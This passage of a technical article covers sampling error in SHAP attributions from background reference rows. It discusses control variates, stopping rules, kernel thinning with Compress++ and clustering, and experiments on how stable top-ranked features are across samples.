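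The adjustment works very well for x_1 × x_2. With 100 references, it reduces the standard error of feature 1's attribution from 0.043 to about 0.012, which would take nearly 1,200 references without it. The earlier sample of 100 rows gave the two features attributions of 0.365 and 0.385, ranking them in the wrong order. After the adjustment, with coefficients fitted to those same 100 rows, the attributions are 0.424 and 0.324, almost exactly the full-data values of 0.425 and 0.325. Real models may benefit much less, and fitting many coefficients to only 100 references adds noise.

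*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) introduces a more general version called ControlSHAP. It approximates the model near the explained row with a quadratic function, whose exact attributions depend only on the data's means and covariances. It then runs both on the same hybrid rows and uses the error in the approximation's estimated attributions to correct the model's. If the errors in the two sets of estimates have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the model's attributions falls by a fraction ρ².

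They tested it on one simulated and four real datasets, drawing 1 or 10 data points per coalition, so the variance they measured came from both the coalitions and the data points. With marginal replacement, the variance for the five highest-ranked features typically fell by 3% to 94% for logistic regression and by 4% to 37% for random forests. For neural networks, the change ranged from an 86% reduction to a 1% increase. The quadratic approximation is probably poor for models with steep or abrupt changes.

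More recent work mostly addresses coalition sampling error. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simple model to the coalition values, calculates that model's Shapley values exactly, and uses random coalitions only to correct the remaining error. *Adalina* (2026) also reduces coalition sampling error. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) compares such corrections to survey sampling, where statisticians adjust a sample using known population totals and don't need the adjustment model to be correct. The background adjustment above works the same way, with references in place of coalitions.

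These methods can still help indirectly. According to *shapr* (2025), which documents a package for conditional Shapley values, paired coalitions with corrected weights can match standard KernelSHAP's accuracy with 5% to 50% of the coalitions. An explainer that needs half as many coalitions can use twice as many references for the same number of model evaluations.

### Stopping rules

Some algorithms keep sampling until the estimates seem accurate enough. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stops when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 2.5%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The algorithm draws new coalitions at each step but keeps the same background set, so the standard error does not include background sampling error.

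In the bicycle example, the full-data attributions range from 1 to 47, so this rule would stop at a standard error of about 1.2 rentals, but with 100 references, background sampling alone gives the hour's attribution a standard error of 13. The error estimates for KernelSHAP in *Shapley Values* have the same limitation, although they were accurate for coalition sampling error with only 256 coalitions.

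Stopping as soon as a result looks convincing causes another problem. A 95% test has a 5% chance of a false positive each time, so checking after every batch gives chance more opportunities to produce one. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, offer two solutions for rankings. One uses a stricter test that remains valid however often one checks. The other discards the data for two features after an inconclusive comparison, estimates how many new draws would separate them, and starts again. For features i and j, the estimate is:

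m = (1.96 / gap)² × (σ_i² + σ_j²)

This assumes independent errors, which is reasonable when each feature has its own random draws. When both features share the same references, the variance of their difference should replace the sum of their variances. In the x_1 × x_2 example, where the gap is 0.1, this raises the required number of references from 130 to 188. Even with 188, only about half of all samples would give an interval that excludes zero. An 80% chance would require about 385.

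### A procedure for users

A user can apply these results with ordinary SHAP software:

1. **Choose the largest acceptable error in the model's own units.** In the loan example, the two largest attributions were 0.10 and 0.03, so an error of 0.01 would be small enough to tell them apart.

2. **Run a pilot.** Draw perhaps 1,000 references at random from all the available data and explain a few varied rows, since σ differs between them. If the software can explain a row against one reference at a time, calculate the standard deviation of those attributions.

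3. **Use batches if the software returns only averages.** Divide the 1,000 references into 20 batches of 50 and run the explainer once per batch. Multiplying the standard deviation of the 20 results by √50 gives an estimate of σ. Dividing it by √20 gives the standard error of their average. With only 20 batches, the interval should use 2.09 instead of 1.96. Batches of up to 100 rows also avoid the SHAP library's automatic limit. If the software samples coalitions, use different random coalitions for each batch, so that the results include both kinds of error.

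4. **Calculate m for the features that matter.** To be 95% confident about 20 features at once, replace 1.96 with 3.02, which requires about 2.4 times as many references. If m is unaffordable, accept a larger error or try a control variate.

5. **Compare two features directly.** Subtract one attribution from the other within each reference or batch, then calculate an interval for the average difference. This automatically accounts for the correlation between their errors. If the interval includes zero, the sample doesn't establish which feature ranks higher.

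6. **Draw the final sample.** If the pilot determined m through the observed gap between two features, use new references for the final comparison.

7. **Check the base value.** Average the model's output over all the available rows and compare it with the base value from the sample. In about 95% of random samples, the difference is less than 1.96 times the standard deviation of the model's outputs, divided by √m. A much larger difference suggests that the references aren't a random sample, perhaps because someone took the first 100 rows of a sorted table. As noted earlier, a small difference doesn't show that the individual attributions are accurate.

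The pilot's results can be reused. If the batches are the same size, averaging their attributions gives the attribution for all 1,000 references, and the explainer evaluates about as many hybrid rows as it would in a single run with the same coalitions.

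## Can better-chosen rows reduce the error?

A random sample misrepresents the data by chance, so choosing rows that match the data more closely can reduce the error without adding references. In the x_1 × x_2 example, the four kinds of reference make up 25%, 30%, 20% and 25% of the data. If we pick 5, 6, 4 and 5 rows of the respective kinds, those 20 rows have the same proportions as the data and give exactly the full-data attributions. A random sample of 20 would give feature 1 a standard error of 0.095, more than a fifth of its attribution.

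Exact matches are rare in real data, because with a dozen numerical features hardly any two rows are alike. In the first hiring example, no set of five rows gives gender the same attribution as the full data does. The practical aim is a subset as close to the full data as possible, by a measure that software can calculate without running the model.

### How kernel thinning picks rows

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is such a measure. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two rows. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

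k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the rows, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows. Identical rows have a similarity of 1, and very distant rows have a similarity close to 0. The MMD between a subset and the full data is then:

MMD² = average k within the full data + average k within the subset − 2 × average k between the two

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's average over the subset and its average over the full data, among all functions with a norm of at most 1. The norm grows with a function's size and steepness. If the MMD is small, every reasonably smooth function has nearly the same average over both sets.

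Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, developed an algorithm that finds a subset with a low MMD:

1. Take the rows two at a time, and send one row of each pair to half A and the other to half B.
2. For each pair, work out which assignment would keep the halves more alike, and choose it with a higher probability.
3. Halve each half in the same way until the subsets are small enough. Five rounds turn 1,024 rows into 32 subsets of 32 rows each.
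4. Add an ordinary random sample of the same size as an extra candidate, and keep whichever candidate has the lowest MMD from the full data.
5. Go through the chosen rows one at a time, replacing each with the row from the full data that lowers the MMD most.

In step 2, the algorithm provisionally gives the first row of the pair to half A. It then swaps the two rows with probability ½ × (1 − α/a), limited to the range 0 to 1. The number α is positive if half A has too few rows like the first one, and negative if it has too many. The probability is ½ when α is 0, and the threshold a, which the algorithm updates as it goes, sets how strongly α changes it.

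Kernel herding, an older method, always adds whichever point helps most. It often works well, but according to Dwivedi and Mackey, its best known guarantee with kernels like the Gaussian was no better than the one for random sampling. Kernel thinning has a stronger guarantee, and step 4 ensures that its result never has a higher MMD than the random sample it started with.

### Compress++

Kernel thinning compares every row with every other row, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Distribution Compression in Near-linear Time*, avoid most of these comparisons with their method, Compress++. It divides the data into blocks, combines the blocks four at a time, and halves each combined block before the next round of combining.

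Suppose we want 128 rows out of 16,384. With the setting that Shetty and colleagues used in their experiments, the method goes as follows:

| Step | Sets of rows after the step | Rows in each |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the data into blocks | 64 | 256 |
| Join four sets and halve the result | 16 | 512 |
| Join four sets and halve the result | 4 | 1,024 |
| Join four sets and halve the result | 1 | 2,048 |
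| Thin the remaining set | 1 | 128 |

No halving step handles more than 4,096 rows. By their formula, the whole procedure takes about 55 million similarity calculations, whereas comparing all the rows directly takes 268 million. The advantage grows with the number of rows, n, because the running time is at most proportional to n × (log n)³ instead of n².

In their tests, kernel thinning took 20 minutes to thin 65,000 points with 10 features, and Compress++ took a minute and a half. For 250,000 points with 100 features, kernel thinning took more than a day and Compress++ took less than an hour. The two methods had about the same MMD in both tests.

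The shortcut can reduce accuracy. Shetty and colleagues prove that it raises the guaranteed limit on the MMD by a factor of at most four, provided the method keeps enough rows until the final step. The example keeps 16 times as many rows as it finally needs. This is too few for that proof but enough for another of their results, which limits the increase for any single function to a factor of √2.

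### How much the theory promises

With √n random rows, the MMD from the underlying distribution shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). Kernel thinning can do much better, depending on how often the data contain extreme values. The table leaves out constants, and d is the number of features:

| √n rows chosen by | Tails of the data and kernel | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any | n^(−1/4) |
| Kernel thinning | Bounded | n^(−1/2) × √(log n) |
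| Kernel thinning | Like a normal distribution | n^(−1/2) × √((log n)^(d/2 + 1) × log log n) |
| Kernel thinning | Exponential | n^(−1/2) × √((log n)^(d + 1) × log log n) |

For 10,000 rows in the bounded case, the rate is about 0.03 with 100 thinned rows and 0.1 with 100 random rows. Random sampling would need over 1,000 rows to reach 0.03.

These results also require a smooth kernel. Dwivedi and Mackey assume that the kernel has a "square root", meaning a second, less smooth kernel that produces the first when combined with itself:

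k(x, y) = ∫ k_rt(x, z) × k_rt(y, z) dz

The Gaussian kernel has a square-root kernel, which is another Gaussian that is narrower by a factor of √2. Sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels also have one, but the Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak, does not. *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) extends the method to kernels without a square root and proves that the error still falls faster than with random sampling.

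The number of features is a bigger problem. The Gaussian kernel belongs in the third line of the table, even if the data are bounded. For 9,045 rows and 13 features, the logarithmic factor in that line is about 5,900, while replacing n^(−1/4) with n^(−1/2) gains only a factor of about 10. Taken at face value, the formula gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of this size.

In the worst case, no method can do much better. *Kernel Thinning* cites a proof by Phillips and Tai that, for some datasets, any choice of √n rows has an MMD of at least the order of √d × n^(−1/2) or n^(−1/4), whichever is smaller. When d is larger than √n, the bound is n^(−1/4), the same order as for random rows. The MNIST images have 784 pixels, so d is far larger than √n for every validation set in this section.

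Real images are much less varied than this worst case allows, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and most possible pixel patterns look nothing like a digit. *Low-Rank Thinning* (Carrell, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees that are tighter for such data. They apply to any kernel and any dataset, and depend on how many dimensions are needed to approximate the similarities between rows. If the data lie on a smooth surface with d* dimensions, the exponent of the logarithm in the Gaussian guarantee depends on d* instead of d. A dataset with hundreds of features that vary together in only a few ways can therefore have a much better guarantee than the number of features suggests.

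The constants are still large. Carrell and colleagues also give an exact formula for random sampling, in which the average squared MMD is:

(1/m) × (n − m)/(n − 1) × (1 − average similarity between rows)

For 128 of 16,384 rows with independent, standardised features and a common choice of σ, this gives a typical MMD of about 0.06. Their upper limit for thinning, which holds with 90% probability, is at least 0.12, even if one dimension is enough to describe the similarities. The theory explains why thinning should eventually give a lower MMD, but it doesn't prove that this happens with 128 rows.

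Each attribution is the average of one function of the reference, so an explanation doesn't need every smooth function to have the right average. For a single function, *Generalized Kernel Thinning* gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of features. With 128 of 16,384 rows, this guarantee limits the spread of the error to about 0.03 for a function with a norm of 1, compared with 0.09 for random rows. Both figures are upper limits, so the improvement for a particular function can be larger or smaller.

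### From a low MMD to an accurate attribution

Baniecki and colleagues call their method "compress then explain": thin the data first, then use the chosen rows as the background sample. To justify it, they state a limit on the error in a coalition value:

error ≤ C × distance between the two sets of rows

C is the largest absolute value of the model's output. The distance is the square root of ∫(p − q)², where p and q are smoothed densities of the full data and the subset.

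The proof has a gap. It first uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives:

(∫ f × (p − q))² ≤ ∫ f² × ∫ (p − q)²

It then replaces ∫ f² with C². This is valid if the region of possible inputs has volume at most 1, but otherwise ∫ f² can be as large as C² times the volume.

A model with one feature shows that the proposition's limit can fail. Suppose the feature runs from 0 to 100, and the model outputs 1 below 50 and −1 above. If the data are spread evenly over the lower half and the subset over the upper half, the average outputs differ by 2. But C is 1 and the distance is 0.2, so the proposition limits the difference to 0.2.

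In five of the datasets that Baniecki and colleagues use, every feature lies between 0 and 1, so the input region has a volume of 1, but smoothing with a Gaussian spreads the densities beyond it. The other datasets have standardised features, which often range from about −3 to 3. With ten such features, the volume is about 60 million, and C would have to be multiplied by the square root of that volume, nearly 8,000.

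A second problem is that SHAP averages the model's output over actual rows, whereas the proposition compares averages over smoothed densities, which amounts to adding random noise to every row. The paper's limit for global explanations uses the same proof, so it has the same problems.

The definition of MMD gives a sound alternative. If φ_i(r), the single-reference attribution, is a function in the kernel's space with norm ‖φ_i‖, then:

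|sample attribution − full-data attribution| ≤ ‖φ_i‖ × MMD

This holds because dividing φ_i by its norm gives a function with a norm of 1, and the MMD is the largest difference in averages for such functions. It requires no smoothing and doesn't depend on the volume of the inputs.

However, the norm is finite only for functions in the kernel's space. The Gaussian kernel's space contains only very smooth functions, with no jumps or corners. A decision tree's output jumps whenever a feature crosses a threshold, and its single-reference attributions usually jump too, which puts them outside the space.

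There is technically a way around this, but the resulting limit on the error may be too large to be useful. The attribution error depends only on the values of φ_i at the n available rows, and some smooth function matches them all, though its norm may be very large. With the kernel width that Baniecki and colleagues use, a function with norm N can change by at most N × t/√(2d) between two rows a distance t apart. Suppose a model has d = 13 features, and an attribution jumps from 0 to 1 between two rows only 0.01 apart. The norm must then be at least 510. Even with an MMD of 0.01, the limit on the error would be at least 5.1, which is useless for a model that predicts probabilities.

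Neural networks with ReLU units have corners, so they aren't in the space either, but a smooth function with a moderate norm can often approximate them well. For trees, the theory gives little reason to expect an improvement, so evidence that thinning helps has to come from experiments.

### The experiments of Baniecki and colleagues

Baniecki and colleagues compared thinned and random samples on three groups of datasets.

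| Datasets | Models | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from OpenXAI, with 7 to 23 features | Neural networks supplied with the data | SHAP, SAGE |
| 30 from OpenML, with fewer than 32 features | XGBoost, with 200 trees | SHAP, SAGE, feature effects |
| 18 from OpenML, with 32 or more features | Neural networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units | Expected gradients |

OpenXAI is a benchmark for explanation methods, and OpenML is a public collection of datasets. The OpenXAI datasets include the Adult census data, the COMPAS data on reoffending, two credit datasets and one synthetic dataset. The feature effects are partial dependence plots for one or two features.

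The researchers used only datasets with more than 1,000 validation rows. For each dataset, they treated the explanation computed from all n validation rows as the correct answer. They then repeated the calculation 33 times per method with about √n rows, chosen either at random or by Compress++, and measured the mean absolute error. They used 32 rows for datasets with about 1,000, and 128 for both the Adult data (9,045 rows) and the largest OpenXAI dataset (20,442 rows).

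For SHAP and SAGE, thinning reduced the error by 20% to 45%. For expected gradients, it reduced the error by 35% on MNIST, 40% on Fashion-MNIST, and 21% on CIFAR-10. The errors also varied less between runs. Thinned samples also identified the most important features more accurately, although rankings can still change between samples.

Baniecki and colleagues also report that thinning often achieves the same accuracy as random sampling with a half to a third of the rows. This is the same result in another form. The error of a random sample is proportional to 1/√m, so doubling the rows reduces it by 29% and tripling them reduces it by 42%. We can convert each reduction into a number of random rows in the same way:

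| Result | Reduction in error | Random rows needed to match one thinned row |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and SAGE, smallest gain | 20% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21% | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 35% | 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 2.8 |
| SHAP and SAGE, largest gain | 45% | 3.3 |

Most of these figures are consistent with the claim, but the smallest gains are less than those from doubling the sample.

The expected-gradients results are the easiest to interpret because Baniecki and colleagues averaged the gradient over 50 points on each line, so nearly all of the error should come from the choice of references. For SHAP, coalition sampling error may have made the gain look smaller than it was. With its default settings, KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition of the seven COMPAS features, but not of the 13 in the Adult data.

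The paper's appendix shows some larger improvements. In one comparison on the COMPAS data, the SHAP error fell by 86%, from 0.0227 to 0.0032. Achieving the same reduction with random rows would take about 50 times as many. On heloc, one of the credit datasets, the error fell by 38%. These are single examples, so they are less informative than the averages over 33 runs. COMPAS may also be unusually easy to match because it has so few features.

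Thinning takes almost no time compared with the explanation itself. Going from 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second on a personal computer, while the KernelSHAP run on the Adult data took half an hour. Thinning two larger datasets, with 25,000 film reviews and 50,000 photographs, took five to ten seconds using 512 to 768 features that neural networks had extracted.

### Why the gains aren't larger

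The measured improvements from thinning are mostly less than a factor of two. If the error of a thinned sample shrank in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, 128 thinned rows could be about 11 times as accurate as 128 random ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The width of the kernel is one likely reason. Baniecki and colleagues set σ to √(2d), following Shetty and colleagues. When every feature lies between 0 and 1, this makes the similarity of any two rows at least 0.78, so the MMD depends mainly on the features' averages and, to a lesser extent, on their squares and pairwise products. Thinning therefore works much like the control variate that corrects a sample with full-data averages. It removes the part of the error that comes from differences in these quantities and leaves much of the rest.

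On this view, the 35% improvement on MNIST means that thinning removed about 58% of the variance, since 0.65² is 0.42. This view could also explain why thinning helps tree models. An XGBoost model's output has jumps, but it may still follow a smooth trend across the data, and thinning can balance the references with respect to that trend. Baniecki and colleagues found that the Gaussian kernel worked well, and they leave other kernels and tuning Compress++'s settings for future work.

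Rare values are probably harder to balance. Baniecki and colleagues also used LIME, a different explanation method, on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and combined the results for many reviews to find the most important words. Rare words distorted the results, so they needed eight times as many reviews as usual. Even then, in the example they show, the random sample had no review containing the important word "superbly", and the thinned sample had none containing "disgrace".

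### Clustering as an alternative

Baniecki and colleagues also tested k-medoids, which divides the data into clusters and, unlike k-means, picks a real row from the centre of each. It was slower than thinning, it didn't consistently match the data better than random sampling, and its explanations often had larger errors.

In our example with four kinds of reference, k-medoids with four clusters would pick one row of each kind, because every row is then identical to the centre of its cluster. But giving the four rows equal weight treats each kind as 25% of the data, when the true shares of (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 30% and 20%. Both features get an attribution of 0.375, although the full-data values are 0.425 and 0.325. Running the algorithm again gives the same wrong values, so the result looks stable.

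Unlike thinning, k-medoids is designed to choose rows so that every row in the data has a chosen row nearby, which is useful for showing people typical examples. An accurate average also requires the right number of chosen rows in each part of the data. K-medoids also picks rows near the centers of clusters and leaves out the edges, so features tend to vary less in the chosen rows than in the full data.

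### Foreground rows and categories

For SAGE, Baniecki and colleagues found that thinning's average improvement over random sampling was smaller when they used the chosen rows as both foreground and background data than when they used them only as background data.

This makes sense because SAGE compares predictions with real outcomes, while thinning uses only the features. Two people with nearly the same features can have different outcomes, so the selected rows can have the right mix of ages and incomes but, by chance, too many unexpected defaults. Unless there are too many rows to process, it is better to thin only the background data and keep all the foreground rows.

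Baniecki and colleagues suggest thinning in a way that also preserves the distribution of outcomes. In *Conditional Distribution Compression via the Kernel Conditional Mean Embedding*, Broadbent, Allison and colleagues (2025) developed two kinds of methods that could do this. The first preserves the joint distribution of features and outcomes, and the second preserves the distribution of outcomes given the features. In their experiments, the best method of the second kind performed better. But SAGE averages over pairs of features and outcomes, so the joint distribution seems the more natural target. Their algorithms also adjust the values in the compressed dataset instead of only selecting existing rows, so the reference rows could describe people who don't exist.

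Categorical features such as occupation pose a different problem, because the Gaussian kernel requires numerical distances. For the OpenML datasets, Baniecki and colleagues used target encoding, which replaces each category with a number based on the outcomes of the rows in it. For example, if 12% of nurses and 30% of builders default, those percentages can replace the job titles. They encoded the categories before training, so the models used the encoded values too.

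For models that need the original categories, they suggest either using the encoded values only to choose rows or ignoring the categories when choosing. With the first option, if 12% of both nurses and teachers default, the two occupations get the same encoded value, so the chosen rows may contain too many of one and too few of the other. Ignoring occupation leaves its balance mostly to chance, as in a random sample.

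### Using thinned rows in practice

The features should be on similar scales before thinning. If income is in dollars, most pairs of people differ by hundreds or thousands, and the Gaussian kernel with the usual width gives them almost zero similarity. Nearly every subset then has the same MMD, so thinning is no better than random sampling.

Compress++ is available in the Python package goodpoints and takes about three lines to add to an existing script. But the SHAP example that Baniecki and colleagues provide passes the chosen rows to SHAP's Independent masker without raising its 100-row limit. If thinning selects 128 rows, the masker randomly discards 28 of them. If the 128 thinned rows had a 35% lower error than 128 random ones, the advantage would fall to about 26% after the masker cut both samples to 100 rows.

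Choosing √n rows isn't always enough, either. For the bicycle model's test set of about 8,800 hours, Compress++ would pick about 128 rows. With 128 random rows, the standard error of the hour's attribution is 11.5 rentals. Reducing it by 35% gives 7.5, still more than twice the attribution. Kernel thinning can keep more rows if it stops halving earlier, but apart from the film-review experiment, Baniecki and colleagues tested only thinned samples of about √n rows.

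The usual confidence interval, ± 1.96 × s/√m, doesn't apply to thinned rows because it assumes independent draws. It will usually be too wide because it ignores the balancing. A user can instead run the thinning several times with different random seeds and compare the attributions. This shows how much the result depends on the random choices, but not any error that all the runs share. To check for shared error, the user can compute the full-data attributions for a few explained rows and compare them with the thinned results.

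## Do the most important features stay the same when the sample changes?

Even when the average error is small, different background samples can put different features at the top of the list. This matters because a rejected applicant or a reviewer often sees only the top few. Hwang and colleagues explained the same predictions of the same models with several background samples and compared the results. Their four main datasets were:

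| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Training rows | Explained rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Whether a loan applicant is a bad risk | 16 | 790 | 198 |
| Diabetes | Whether a patient has diabetes | 8 | 313 | 79 |
| ACS Income | Whether someone earns more than $50,000 | 8 | 36,768 | 9,192 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Whether a borrower falls seriously behind on payments within two years | 10 | 36,000 | 9,000 |

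On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network and an FT-Transformer, which is a larger type of neural network designed for tables. They explained every prediction five times with 100 references, using a new background seed each time, and compared the five runs in all ten possible pairs. They chose the references in four ways:

- **Random rows:** 100 training rows, drawn without replacement.
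- **Kernel thinning:** 100 training rows whose distribution stays close to the full data.
- **Stratified rows:** 20 random rows from each fifth of the training data, ordered by predicted probability.
- **K-means:** 100 cluster centres, with each feature rounded to the nearest value in the data.

The results below are for KernelSHAP, but permutation SHAP showed similar patterns. Coalition sampling may have added to the differences between runs on German Credit, but not on the other three datasets.

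### Measuring disagreement

Hwang and colleagues used three measures. One is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature's attribution. The other two depend only on how the features rank by absolute attribution.

Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index. For the top three features, it is 0 if two runs share all three, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three differ. Rank-biased overlap compares the two runs' top feature, then their top two, and so on down the whole list, giving less weight to each further step.

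To judge whether a distance is large, they compared it with a threshold based on random explanations. For Euclidean distance, they imagined two explanations that each divide a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with 60% to 80% going on average to the top third of the features. For the rank measures, they imagined two rankings made by slightly shuffling the same list. The probability of a shuffled ranking is proportional to q^k, where k is the number of feature pairs whose order differs from the original list. They tried values of q from 0.3 to 0.5 and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

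These thresholds depend on the chosen parameters and aren't significance tests. The top-three threshold is below 0.5, so replacing a single feature is enough to exceed it. By direct calculation, two rankings shuffled with q = 0.3 would have different top threes, and so exceed the threshold, about 57% of the time. It's therefore simplest to read the top-three percentages as how often the top three changed.

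### How often the top features changed

Among the five models, the FT-Transformer had the highest rates of top-three changes with random rows. The table shows how often two of its runs disagreed:

| Dataset | Different leading feature, random rows | Different leading feature, kernel thinning | Different top three, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% | 30% |
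| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% | 49% |

On ACS Income, the top three features changed in 24% of comparisons. On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs with random rows disagreed even on the leading feature for 67.7% of borrowers.

On German Credit, the top feature was fairly stable, but longer lists were not. Averaged over the four ways of choosing references, the top two features changed in 14% of comparisons, the top three in 26% and the top five in 46%.

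Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the spread of several runs instead of a single explanation. Their example is the refused German Credit applicant whose two explanations had no top-three feature in common. The model gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and five runs with random rows gave these attributions:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
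|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

Someone who saw only one of these runs could have concluded that existing credit lines were the second most important reason for the refusal, or that they hardly mattered. This applicant is an extreme case, though. For the median German Credit applicant, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

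### Small gaps between attributions

The same explanations looked stable when compared by Euclidean distance. With 100 or more references, at most about 0.2% of comparisons exceeded the threshold for either type of neural network on any of the four datasets.

The two results are compatible because a small change can reverse the order of two close attributions. Suppose a borrower's two largest attributions are 0.021 and 0.019 in one run, and 0.019 and 0.021 in the next. The leading feature has changed, but the Euclidean distance between the two runs' attributions is about 0.003. Hwang and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit, more than 40 times as large.

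That threshold is probably too high for this dataset. It is based on a total attribution of 0.4, the average across the datasets, but only 6.7% of these borrowers fell seriously behind, so most predictions are likely to be low, with small attributions. No comparison for either neural network exceeded the threshold, even with only 25 references, but on ACS Income, up to 32% of the FT-Transformer's comparisons did with the same number.

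Small gaps may also explain why confident predictions don't always have stable explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (below 0.1 or above 0.9) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were sometimes less stable for the confident ones, depending on the model.

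If a borrower's predicted risk is 0.04 and the base value is 0.07, the ten attributions add up to −0.03. The sampling error can still be large, because it depends partly on how many high-risk borrowers the sample includes. A random 100 rows would include about seven borrowers who fell seriously behind, give or take two or three. This account is plausible but untested, since Hwang and colleagues report average attributions and not the gaps within individual explanations.

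### Using more references

The rate of disagreement about the FT-Transformer's top three features on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% with 100 random reference rows to 19% with 1,600. On some datasets, though, a larger sample occasionally gave slightly more disagreement than a smaller one.

Increasing the number of references from 100 to 1,600 should reduce the standard error to about a quarter. That could make a reversal very rare for one pair of features with a clear gap, but among 9,000 borrowers there will always be some whose third and fourth features are almost tied. If the gaps are spread evenly near zero, the rate of disagreement falls in proportion to the standard error, which would take it from 49% to about 12%. The actual drop was smaller, perhaps because the error with 100 references was already larger than many of the gaps, so the rate at 100 was lower than proportionality would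 imply. If the rate is proportional to the error from 1,600 references onwards, reducing it to 5% would take about 14,000 of the 36,000 training rows.

On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced the disagreement to practically zero. On German Credit, the top three features for the neural networks still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons when all 790 rows were used. Since every run then had the same references, the remaining disagreement most likely came from coalition sampling.

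Other work also suggests that coalition sampling can change the top features. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) describes three KernelSHAP runs with identical settings that each picked a different set of four relevant features for the same dry bean, and attributes this mainly to the random coalitions. Goldwasser and Hooker tested whether explanations of a neural network on German Credit used enough coalition samples to establish the feature ranking. At the 5% significance level, they couldn't confirm even the leading feature for more than a quarter of the applicants.

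The problem can be worse with many features. Hwang and colleagues also explained predictions for a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, using 100 references and 1,024 coalitions. The leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons, and the top three in 78% to 84%. Kernel thinning helped only slightly. Much of this disagreement could come from sampling so few of the possible coalitions, but the experiment doesn't separate that error from background sampling error.

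Global rankings can be much more stable because they average over many explained rows. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) reports a test on models of alkali-activated slag, a cement substitute, with 7 to 23 features. The global KernelSHAP rankings were very similar with 50, 100, 150 and 200 references. Each ranking combined the test rows from ten random splits of the data, which would have averaged out some of the noise, so the result doesn't show that 50 references are enough to explain one prediction. It also doesn't hold for every global ranking. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of features in their hospital model still varied with 1,000 references.

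### Why k-means looks stable

With k-means, the runs agreed closely with one another but were often further from the full-data explanation. On Give Me Some Credit, the mean Euclidean distance from the full-data result was:

| References | Mean distance across the five models |
|---|---|
| Random rows | 0.006 to 0.010 |
| Kernel thinning | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| K-means | 0.026 to 0.051 |

Hwang and colleagues reported k-means distances roughly three to eight times those of the other two methods. Depending on the model, the top three features in 78% to 90% of the k-means explanations differed from the top three found with the full data.

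K-means runs agree because the algorithm tends to find similar cluster centres from different seeds, so any error caused by using those centres appears in every run. Suppose 5% of the people in a cluster have missed one payment and the rest have missed none. The average of 0.05 rounds to zero, so the cluster's representative has no missed payments. KernelSHAP gives larger clusters more weight, but this doesn't restore the missed payments to the background data.

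Some of the full-data comparisons for neural networks are unreliable. The attributions plus the base value should equal the model's prediction, but for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, this sum differed by as much as 0.216 between the sampled and full-data results, so the two sets of explanations may not describe exactly the same model. On Diabetes, the largest difference was 0.031.

The tree models don't have this problem, and k-means shows the same weakness with them. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of explanations with k-means, compared with 6% with random rows. This difference comes entirely from the references. It matters in practice because the SHAP library suggests k-means for large background datasets.

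### Why kernel thinning doesn't settle the ranking

Baniecki and colleagues also tested kernel thinning on Give Me Some Credit, with a different neural network. Compared with random rows, thinning reduced the mean absolute error by 39% for KernelSHAP and 32% for permutation SHAP.

In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, thinning reduced disagreement about the leading feature by a quarter, from 42.9% to 32.0% of comparisons. Disagreement about the top two features fell from 52.6% to 37.8%. These results are reasonably consistent with the 39% smaller error. If disagreement falls at most in proportion to the error, the leading feature would still differ in at least 26% of comparisons. Lower average error makes a change of leader less likely, but the leader can still change when two features are almost tied.

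The two groups also measured different things. Baniecki and colleagues averaged the error over all the features, including low-ranked ones. Hwang and colleagues calculated their rates for the leading features by comparing one sampled explanation with another, so errors in either can cause a disagreement.

Thinning didn't help in every case. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 16% of explanations with thinned rows and 6% with random rows. The jumps in a tree's output may make thinning less useful, although Baniecki and colleagues found improvements with XGBoost. Hwang and colleagues tried only five background samples per method, so chance could account for some of the difference.

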